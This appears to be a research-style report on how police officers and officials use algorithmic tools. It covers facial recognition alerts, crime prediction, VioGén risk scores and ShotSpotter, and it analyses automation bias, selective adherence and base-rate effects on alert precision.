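The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and in 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but add that respondents on a government-run panel may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as people forget it.

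### How much weight American professionals give an algorithm

American respondents gave more weight to an algorithm than to people. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 people, of whom 29% had worked in law enforcement. In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The new estimate supposedly came from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves. The study measured its influence as

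weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts at 30%, receives advice of 60% and ends at 40% has moved a third of the way to the advice, so its weight is one third. Respondents gave the advice a weight of less than one half in 79% of cases. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. The results did not differ detectably between police and lawyers.

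Respondents' comments about algorithms were a poor guide to how they used them. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed their estimate to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. Asking officers whether they trust a tool is therefore a weak way to find out whether they over-rely on it.

In the second experiment, respondents said whether they would approve a search warrant. A match from facial recognition software persuaded them about as much as an eyewitness and slightly more than an anonymous informant. In the third, on prison sentences, respondents followed an algorithm's advice about as closely as a judge's, but less closely than a probation officer's.

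Kennedy and colleagues conclude that these professionals do not show algorithm aversion. But they compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, and algorithm aversion can also mean preferring one's own judgement. A weight below one half was too low if the algorithm was much more accurate than the respondents, but even a small weight may have been too high if it was less accurate. The profiles contained nothing that clearly contradicted the algorithm, which may be one reason these respondents seemed more willing to use it than the Dutch school board members.

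### Telling selective adherence from automation bias

Selective adherence and automation bias often lead to the same decision. The table shows what an officer would typically do in three situations, depending on how they use the tool.

| How the officer uses the tool | Wrong output that fits the officer's view | Wrong output that conflicts with it | Correct output that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
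| Automation bias | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Selective adherence | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Effective checking | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Automation bias and selective adherence both lead an officer to accept a wrong output that fits what the officer already believes. Many cases reported in the news are of this kind. In the Dutch benefits scandal, tax employees manually checked families flagged by an algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority later found that both the automated selection and the employees' investigations were discriminatory. The records could have looked the same whether an employee trusted the algorithm or already suspected foreign families.

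Most field data also lack a record of what the officer thought before seeing the output. Asking afterwards is unreliable, because someone who has just read "low risk" may sincerely believe they had thought so all along. Kennedy and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting a first answer before giving any advice. Mehrotra and colleagues did the same, and they also distinguish the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the machine's output, from the switch rate. The switch rate measures how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's, and only this rate shows that the advice changed a decision.

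A good test also needs to assign the output at random, so that it agrees with some officers' views and conflicts with others'. It needs a right answer that the researchers know and a group that receives no advice. Even without random assignment, researchers can learn something by comparing how people with similar scores are treated. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Megan Stevenson of criminal cases in Kentucky, where judges had to consider risk scores starting in 2011. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Simple deference to the scores would not produce that pattern, although the cases may also have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

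### Colombian officers and unreported crime

Some of the strongest evidence of selective adherence among police comes from Colombia, in an experiment where the researchers knew the right answers. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, tested 182 captains of the national police, many of whom had recently been responsible for allocating patrols. The captains saw pairs of fictitious neighbourhoods and earned money for picking the one with more crime. For each neighbourhood they knew the number of crimes reported and the reporting rate, which is the share of crimes that residents report to the police. The answer takes one division:

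number of crimes = number of reports ÷ reporting rate

Suppose neighbourhood A has 120 reported crimes and a reporting rate of 75%, while neighbourhood B has 100 reported crimes and a rate of 50%. B had more crimes (200) than A (160), although A has more reports.

When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When they had to adjust for the reporting rate to get the right answer, they chose correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If they made unrelated mistakes equally often in both situations, they must have relied on the raw number of reports in about two thirds of decisions.

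A later draft, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026), adds that 36% of the officers did not look at the reporting rates when they could choose which information to see. Officers who had recently analysed crime reports to plan patrols were more likely to look than those in administrative jobs. Making the rates more prominent did not help.

For some of the decisions, the researchers gave one group advice from a correct algorithm, which adjusted for reporting rates, and another group advice from a faulty one, which did not. A third group received no advice. The officers knew which algorithm they had, and neither improved accuracy on average. Officers who already adjusted for reporting rates followed the correct algorithm and overrode the faulty one. Officers who ignored reporting rates, whom the correct algorithm could have helped most, tended to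 override it and follow the faulty one.

This fits selective adherence much better than automation bias, because officers often rejected advice that conflicted with their own method. It also shows that selective adherence does not require prejudice. The neighbourhoods were fictitious, so the officers could not have disliked the residents or relied on local knowledge. They misunderstood what crime reports measure and judged the algorithms on that basis. Officers were not randomly assigned to ignore reporting rates, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

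The mistake can also reinforce itself. In one version of the task, the two cities had the same level of crime but different reporting rates, and officers came to expect more crime in the city with the higher reporting rate. In another, when an officer chose a city, the reporting rate in its next neighbourhood rose by 15 percentage points and the other city's fell by the same amount, to mimic patrols uncovering crimes. When the researchers combined the two features, 37% of officers settled into a cycle of overestimating crime in the same city.

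Reporting rates differ widely outside the laboratory. González and colleagues cite a national survey in which Colombians had reported 43% of crimes in Bogotá but only 22% in rural areas. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a prediction program for Bogotá that learned from victims' reports, and its predictions shifted away from areas where victims reported less. An officer who ignores reporting rates would probably find such predictions convincing, because they don't account for those rates either.

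### Patrol predictions in practice

Outside experiments, how closely officers follow a patrol prediction depends partly on their orders. Albert Meijer and colleagues compared similar prediction programs in the Netherlands and Germany. According to Selten and colleagues' summary of the research, Dutch officers treated their program as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from the recommendations. Meijer's team called the Amsterdam arrangement an "algorithmic colleague" and the Berlin one an "algorithmic cage", as Mehrotra and colleagues report. The case studies also suggest that frontline staff strongly trust their professional intuition and are unlikely to trust a program that contradicts it.

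A high rate of compliance in Berlin would therefore be weak evidence of automation bias. An officer there might think a forecast was useless but drive to the marked street because a supervisor expected it. In Amsterdam, an officer who visited a marked street might have planned to go there anyway. Selten and colleagues cite another field study, by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, which also found that organisational rules, as well as the technology, affect how officers use these systems.

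Officers who ignore a prediction may be right to do so. Akpinar and colleagues describe two randomised trials. In Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the places the program had selected. A trial in Pittsburgh reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in "temporary hot spots". Ignoring the forecasts may have done little harm in Shreveport but much more in Pittsburgh, and an officer on patrol would have had trouble telling whether their own program worked.

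Officers also skip risk assessments of individuals. Ballucci, Campbell and Gill examined 142 randomly selected police files on partner violence in one Canadian province, after officers there had been trained in a risk tool called ODARA. Officers had used the tool in 60.3% of the cases, and in 70% of those involving physical violence. They may have thought the other cases were less serious or less suited to the tool. Either way, they had judged the risk before deciding whether to calculate it, and a study of completed assessments alone would not show this.

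Durham Constabulary in north-east England used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool to estimate how likely people it had arrested were to reoffend. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026), which reviews police use of AI in England, lists flaws that include overestimating the likelihood of reoffending and discrimination in the data. These flaws would have done most harm if custody officers followed the scores without question, but they don't show that officers did. Officers who routinely discounted high scores might have corrected some of the overestimates, but discounting them only for certain people would have added the officers' own bias.

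### What VioGén's 95% figure can show

Spanish officers keep VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases, a figure people often cite as proof of automation bias. Eticas argues that the system, rather than the officer, therefore decides which protection a woman receives. Eticas may be right, but the figure measures how often officers agree with the system, not how often they change their own judgment to match it.

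Suppose that officers wrote down their own rating before seeing the program's, and that a share *a* of those ratings matched it. Suppose also that officers who already agreed always kept the level. If they ended up keeping it in 95% of all cases, the share of disagreements in which they gave way would be

switch rate = (0.95 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)

The 95% agreement figure alone doesn't establish how often officers deferred to the program when they disagreed with it. If their own ratings matched the program's 94% of the time, they deferred in about 17% of disagreements, but if the ratings matched only 60% of the time, they deferred in about 88%. VioGén's rules also allow officers to raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it, and the records count this as agreement.

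The few changes officers make could also be well or badly chosen. Eticas reports that 45% of cases receive the lowest level, negligible risk. In 1,000 cases, that would be 450 women, of whom about 36, or 8%, later report further harm. Officers who change 5% of levels make 50 changes in every 1,000 cases. They could in principle raise the level for all 36 of these women, or make all 50 changes in the wrong cases, and either way they would keep 95% of the program's results.

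Individual cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Techdirt quotes the New York Times on Lobna Hemid, whom the program rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. They held her husband overnight and released him the next day, and he killed her seven weeks later. About 14% of women with a low rating report further harm, so the rating did not rule it out. Whether the officers made an omission error depends on what other evidence of danger they had.

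It is also unclear whether officers would do better if they relied on VioGén less. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports that published research on VioGén has been fairly positive, though critics point out that the researchers work on the tool with the Spanish government. It also cites a 2019 study by Juan José Medina and colleagues, which found that DASH, a simpler assessment tool, was "at best, weakly predictive" of further abuse. If officers' unaided judgement is no better than DASH, keeping VioGén's risk level in most cases may be the right policy, even when an officer disagrees with the level.

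Outcomes alone would not settle the matter either. When an officer raises a woman's risk level, she receives more protection, which may prevent the violence and make a correct decision look unnecessary. A fair test would need officers' own ratings from before they saw the score, the evidence they had, and the protection each woman received. Outsiders can't run this test at present. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

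## Live alerts for faces, number plates, gunshots and weapons

An officer who receives a live alert often knows nothing about the person it concerns, who may already be walking away, whereas a Spanish officer has usually interviewed the victim before VioGén produces a risk level. The live alert creates the suspicion and also supplies most of the information for checking it. How far officers should trust an alert depends on the share of alerts that are correct, which depends heavily on how many wanted people are present.

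### From the camera to the stop

Live facial recognition begins with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Software picks out each face in the video, converts it into a numerical template and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches a threshold the police have chosen, the system raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. According to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, national guidance is that forces in England and Wales should keep false alerts "to an acceptable level", and no law sets the threshold.

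Facial recognition misses some wanted people. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that, in laboratory tests, the software used in London and South Wales had an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist. At that rate, about one wanted person in nine passes without an alert, and officers do not find out.

When an alert appears, someone compares the two pictures. In London's early trials, a control room operator decided on the balance of probabilities whether the match was credible. British Transport Police describe a shorter process, in which an officer compares the camera image with the person in front of them and decides whether to speak to them.

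An operator in a control room then radios officers on the street. The message describes the person but can easily leave out how doubtful the operator was. A match that the operator thought slightly more likely than not to be correct may reach officers as an instruction to stop a man in a blue jacket. They have little time to ask questions, because someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 metres in half a minute.

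The stop is the best opportunity to check an alert, because officers can ask for a name and a document. It is also when a mistake first affects the person. In London's early trials, officers could scan the fingerprints of people who offered no document, and could arrest those who refused and check their identity at a police station.

### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Alert precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. In a hypothetical example, a camera scans 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted. The system flags 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others.

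true alerts = 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alerts = 99,980 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10

precision = 18 ÷ (18 + 10) ≈ 64%

Now suppose only 2 of the 100,000 are wanted. The system raises an average of 1.8 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so precision falls to about 15%, even though the software's error rates are the same. Officers who had learned to trust it in the first crowd would be wrong about most of the people they stopped in the second.

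Raising the threshold can increase precision. If the system then caught 80% of wanted people but wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 others, the first crowd would produce 16 true alerts and one false one, a precision of 94%. In the second crowd, precision would be about 62%. However, the system would miss twice as many wanted people as before.

Police forces often publish a different figure, false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. With the original threshold, that figure is about 0.01% in both crowds, even though precision is 64% in one and 15% in the other. A camera that never raised an alert would score a perfect 0%. The figure helps estimate how many passers-by the system will wrongly flag, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know the precision.

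### How officers treated alerts in London's first trials

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of the force's ten test deployments, starting in June 2018, and analysed 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible. They tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people whose identity they checked, the system had matched 14 incorrectly and eight correctly.

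Operators had already reviewed the alerts behind those 22 stops, so the human review did not work well either. Operators accepted the first seven alerts that officers could act on, and six of them were wrong. They first rejected an alert almost halfway through the third deployment. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, including two that matched a person in the video to someone of a different sex on the watchlist.

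Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". It looks like automation bias, but the officers were also testing the system, and stopping people was the only way to find out whether a match was correct. Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected matches, so some of them may have been on the watchlist.

Records of individual alerts show how rushed the process could be. On 17 December 2018 in Soho, the radios and tablets failed, and an officer decided very quickly to leave the van and follow a person on foot. It was a false match. The next day, the camera did not capture another person's clothes, so the operators could not give the street team a proper description, and the team never found the person.

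More deliberation did not always produce a better answer. In another case that day, one officer hurried out to intercept someone while colleagues in the van were still comparing the pictures. Because of an apparent age difference, they were starting to think it was probably the wrong person when the identity check confirmed the match.

In the later trials at Romford, some officers carried devices that received alerts directly, and they sometimes stopped people after the control room had rejected the match. To prevent such stops, the control room has to make sure that everyone who has seen the alert knows the match was rejected.

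The system could correctly match a face to an outdated watchlist entry. One correctly identified person said that the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist. Officers checked the national database, found that the person was wanted for a lesser offence, and made an arrest. The researchers counted this as a correct alert because the system had identified the right person. Comparing the pictures more carefully would not have revealed that the watchlist was out of date.

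### What recent deployments show

Police results have improved greatly since those trials. In the table below, the London totals for 2026 are sums of the deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which covers January to mid-October. The previous year's figures come from a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The Australian figures come from the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The Home Office published results from the Welsh port of Holyhead in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which it later updated to include February 2026.

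| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | About 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,880 | 17 | 99.4% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 96.9% |
| Holyhead, November 2025 and February 2026 | About 10,300 | 2 | 0 | Too few alerts to judge |

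London's alerts are correct more often than those in the illustrative example, for two reasons. In 2026 its cameras wrongly flagged about 1 in 270,000 faces, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the example. They also raised about 62 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with 18 in the example. With that many correct alerts, about 86% of London's alerts would have been correct even if the cameras had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 faces.

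The laboratory tests used a watchlist of 10,000 images and found a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 at worst. London's watchlists in 2026 held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 images, which should have made false alerts more likely. The Home Office says the rate in practice has been "far better" than the worst test result. The London record includes about 50 alerts that the force lists as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of them were wrong, precision would still be nearly 98%.

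Western Australia's police reported an error rate of 0.00065%, which is their nine false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1%. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Both percentages are correct, but an officer needs the second to know how often an alert is wrong.

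A trial at London railway stations had very different results with software from the same tested family. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the force had scanned more than 500,000, with still only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. One false alert in half a million faces is a very low rate, but precision in June was zero because the cameras had not found anyone on the watchlist. A single alert is only an extreme illustration of the base-rate problem, but it does show why a force can't assume that precision on a busy high street will carry over to a station.

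A correct alert does not necessarily give officers grounds for arrest. London's 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. Of the 15 correct alerts recorded outside Tooting Broadway station on 26 March 2026, two led to arrests, one to another outcome and 12 to no action. Some people are on watchlists because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers may find that they are complying.

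There is much less evidence on how well officers now catch the errors that remain. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said each of the nine false alerts led to an "interaction" with the person. The force says officers check every alert before acting, but the checks evidently did not prevent any of these interactions. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that the single false alert from fixed cameras in Croydon, where staff watched the video remotely, also led to a stop.

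These encounters were apparently brief, and asking someone's name may be a reasonable way to test a match. But officers caught most of the errors through this identity check, after they had already approached the wrong person. About one London alert in 170 is now wrong, so an officer at deployments with ten alerts each would see a false one about once in 17 deployments. Earlier experiments suggest that people find it hard to stay watchful when errors are this rare.

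Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 were black. The Home Office says that tests found no statistically significant differences by ethnicity at the settings police use. Ten cases are too few to show whether the error rate differs by ethnicity without knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned. If half of them were black, there would be about a 5% chance of eight or more of the ten being black even if the error rate were the same for everyone. If a third were black, the chance would be about 0.3%. The watchlist also matters, because people are more likely to trigger a false alert if many of the faces on it resemble theirs.

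The Metropolitan Police also say that nobody has ever been arrested as a result of a false alert. Whether this is true depends on what "as a result" means. In Soho on 17 December 2018, officers stopped a person after a false match, found the person was wanted for something unrelated to the watchlist, and made an arrest. The arrest may have been justified, but it would not have happened then without the false alert.

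All these results come from the police. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, but accepts that better accuracy makes it harder to oppose the technology as inaccurate. Its remaining objections concern privacy and whether police should scan crowds at all, which greater accuracy would not resolve.

### A number plate that nobody read

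Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates into text and compare the text with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. An alert can be wrong because the software misread a character or the list is out of date.

In San Francisco in 2009, a number-plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The misread number belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck, while Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The photograph was too dark and blurred for the officers in the patrol car to check the number, but they radioed it in, and the dispatcher confirmed that a vehicle with that number was stolen. A sergeant further along the road then stopped Green. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before they discovered the mistake.

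According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the sergeant had been directly behind Green's car but had not compared its full plate with the number from the alert. He apparently assumed that the officers in the first car had already confirmed it. The dispatcher confirmed only that the misread number was on the list, which added no independent evidence. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful.

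The police had several chances to notice the error, but the alert may have seemed more reliable each time it was passed along. The officers with the blurred photograph knew they had not confirmed the plate. The sergeant heard a plate number and a report of a stolen vehicle. If the first message had included "plate not confirmed", he would have had a clear reason to check the plate.

### The cancelled weapon alert in Baltimore County

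AI weapon detection searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Because guns are very rare in schools, most alerts may be false, so schools rely on people to review the images before calling the police.

On 20 October 2025, a system made by Omnilert raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, had been eating crisps outside after football practice and had put the empty packet in his pocket. Police arrived about 20 minutes later with guns drawn, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. They found no weapon. Officers later showed him the picture that had triggered the alert.

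The human review had worked. According to the principal's letter to families and later news reports, the school district's safety staff examined the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The county police said they had responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, although the alert had been uncertain and reviewers had already rejected it.

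The failure was therefore in communicating the cancellation. The officers who pointed their guns at Allen may not have shown automation bias, since a person had told them that he might be armed. A second reviewer of the same picture would not have helped unless the school also had a way to stop anyone from passing on a cancelled alert. Omnilert said that its process had worked as intended, and the superintendent made a similar point about the software signalling for people to look. Those statements fairly describe the first two steps, but they leave out the police response, which was the only part of the process that Allen experienced.

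### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, uses microphones mounted around a neighbourhood. It estimates where a bang came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. Software classifies the sound, and the company's reviewers listen to the recording, usually for less than a minute, before alerting the police.

A gunshot alert gives officers a location but, unlike a face or number-plate alert, usually no suspect, and whoever fired may have left. If officers find nothing, there may have been no shot, or they may have missed the casing.

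Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 of those, or about 11%. The office could link only 1,056 alerts, about 2% of the total, to a documented investigatory stop.

The company, now called SoundThinking, replied that the report had not challenged the system's accuracy, which it put at 97%, and that gunfire often leaves no physical evidence for officers to find. The company is right that 11% is not the system's precision, but the 97% figure relies on police customers reporting errors, and an officer who finds an empty street has little reason to report the alert as wrong. Precision probably lies between the two figures, but neither source provides enough evidence for a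 closer estimate.

The Inspector General also found that some officers gave the number of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. This is a more worrying form of over-reliance than driving to a false alarm. A history of alerts is very little evidence about a particular pedestrian, and if many of the alerts were false, the area has less gunfire than their number suggests.

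Responding to so many alerts, about 97 a day in the Inspector General's study, also takes officers away from other work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (2024), Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated ShotSpotter's effect on responses to emergency calls, using its staggered introduction across Chicago's police districts. After it was introduced, dispatchers took about a minute (about 23%) longer to send officers to the most urgent calls, and officers took nearly two minutes (about 13%) longer to arrive. The delays were larger when fewer officers were on duty, and officers were about 9% less likely to make an arrest.

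The comparison assumes that response times would have changed similarly across districts without ShotSpotter. The larger delays during staff shortages support the explanation that alerts were competing with calls for the same officers. A dispatch rule that gives an unconfirmed alert the same priority as a caller in danger is enough to cause this, even if no individual officer trusts the alerts too much.

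Other studies have found benefits. Anna Goldenberg and colleagues (2019) found that gunshot patients in Camden, New Jersey, reached hospital sooner when ShotSpotter had detected the shooting, although the study did not find a significant difference in deaths. In Kansas City, Missouri, Eric Piza and colleagues found that police collected more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors, but the study did not find a reduction in shootings.

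These findings are compatible with the delays in Chicago. An alert can bring help to a wounded person whom nobody has called about, but an officer searching for casings after a firework sets off a false alert is unavailable for other calls. Whether the alerts are worth the delays depends on their precision, the number of officers on duty and how many shootings residents would have reported anyway. A city could reduce the delays by giving alerts without a supporting emergency call a lower priority when officers are scarce, but officers would then reach some unreported victims later.

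## Facial recognition searches after a crime

The best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition followed searches of stored photographs after a crime. A detective can take days to check the result of such a search, while an officer beside a live camera may have half a minute. Time pressure therefore can't be the main reason that officers accept a wrong match.

### From the scene to an arrest

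A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, which police call the probe image. It usually comes from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media account, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national search software. British forces run around 25,000 searches a month, comparing probe images with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database.

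The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns a candidate list, with the highest score first. One setting limits the number of faces on the list, and another sets the minimum score for inclusion. A trained operator compares the faces with the probe image and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer. That officer should compare the faces again and look for corroboration before arresting anyone.

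The operator and the investigator compare the same two photographs, so if an innocent person looks very like the culprit, the resemblance that misled the operator may also mislead the investigator. Corroboration is the only step that adds new information. A bank record or work rota, for example, can clear someone whom any reviewer would mistake for the culprit.

Mistakes can also begin with the choice of picture. Inspectors found that some users had uploaded images that were blurred or contained several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A poor image makes a reliable match less likely, but the software can still return a list of possible matches, which may be laid out just like one from a clear passport photograph.

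### Why a stranger may top the list

If the culprit has never been in custody, the ideal result is an empty list. Without a minimum score, the software can't produce one, because it always returns the closest faces in the database. A minimum score helps, but a large database may still contain a stranger who exceeds it. If each stranger's photograph has a small chance *p* of doing so, and the database holds *N* photographs, then

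chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each photograph of someone other than the suspect has a 1 in 10 million chance of being returned as a candidate. The chance of at least one false candidate is then about 1.8% in a database of 180,000 photographs and about 85% in a database of 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, because databases hold several photographs of some people and some faces have far more lookalikes than others.

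The same process explains why the top face can be so convincing. Suppose only one photograph in a million looks as much like the culprit as the suspect's does. If police had found the suspect through a car registration, that resemblance would be strong evidence. But a search through 19 million photographs would turn up about 19 that look as similar, and the software would put one of them first. An investigator who thinks "it can't be a coincidence that he looks so much like the man in the video" has forgotten that the search selected him because of that resemblance.

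### Error rates by group and threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often this happens with the Cognitec software that police have used to search the national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and used a test database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not.

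With no minimum score, or threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The first row of the table shows how often it still returned the right person with a threshold. The other rows show how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned at least one wrong face.

| Result | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
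| Right person returned | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Wrong face returned, all searches | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

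At a threshold of 0.80, searches for black women who were not in the database returned a wrong face about one time in ten, while searches for white women who were not in it almost never did. The figure for black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%, still far above the rate for white women. A false match harms the person wrongly listed, not the person in the probe image, and the two usually belong to the same group.

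Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and police chiefs refused to say which threshold officers use. The Home Office has said that at the operational setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

The choice affects how often a list contains only innocent people. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is missing from the database in half of them. At 0.80, the laboratory's rates would give 495 lists containing the culprit and about 14 containing only innocent people, or about 3% of the lists returned. At 0.70, about 163 lists would contain only innocent people, a quarter of those returned. That share would be about 42% if all the probe images showed black women and about 8% if they all showed white men.

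Real searches are probably harder than the laboratory's, because its photographs were mostly clear and police often have only a frame from a shop camera. In 2024 police chiefs briefly raised the threshold, and the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct results. Either many of the lists that disappeared had contained only innocent people, or many real probe images are so poor that even a correct match gets a low score, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

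Newer software may remove much of the problem. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the planned replacement made no errors on the same photographs within a range of thresholds, so its error rates did not differ between groups. Differences reappeared outside that range. Searching a database about a hundred times larger with blurred probe images would be a much harder test. In both evaluations, the laboratory tested the software without operators, so its results don't measure how many wrong faces a person would have rejected.

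### Whether people correct the software

Experiments suggest that people often make mistakes when they check the possible matches that facial recognition software returns. David White, James Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on this task using a system that screened Australian passport applications for identity fraud. Participants compared a photograph with a list of similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database, and decided whether any of them showed the same person. Students made errors on more than half of the lists of adults and more than 60% of the lists of children.

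Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than the students. They may have learned little from practice because they rarely found out which of their decisions were wrong. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group, but would still be wrong on roughly three lists in ten.

A candidate list also affects the person reading it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the pair to be the same or different. The label shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale. The effect was the same whether the judgement supposedly came from a computer or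 a person, although the volunteers trusted people more than computers at this task.

The labels did not make the volunteers worse at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones. The volunteers seem to have examined the faces just as carefully but changed how much resemblance they required to call a pair a match. A reviewer who normally requires a resemblance of seven out of ten might accept six after seeing the word "same". Inattention, which explains many of the errors in flight simulators, is therefore probably not the main cause here, and telling an operator to look harder may not help much.

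Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023) compared people aided by an algorithm with the algorithm alone in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*. In five experiments, people judged pairs of faces after seeing the decision of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. This improved their accuracy considerably, but it never matched that of the system alone. They overruled many of the system's correct decisions. They also failed to correct many of its mistakes, even on pairs that people judging alone got right at least 89% of the time.

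With Daniel Sturman, they repeated the comparison in 2024 with 160 people and a system that was right 95% of the time. People with more trust in automation improved more, and a few scored 100%, but the average score was again below the system's. The system's score is hard to beat because it makes only five mistakes in 100 decisions. Someone who corrects half of them gains 2.5 correct decisions, but loses 2.85 by overruling 3% of the other 95. To beat the system's score, a reviewer has to overrule wrong decisions at more than 19 times the rate at which they overrule right ones.

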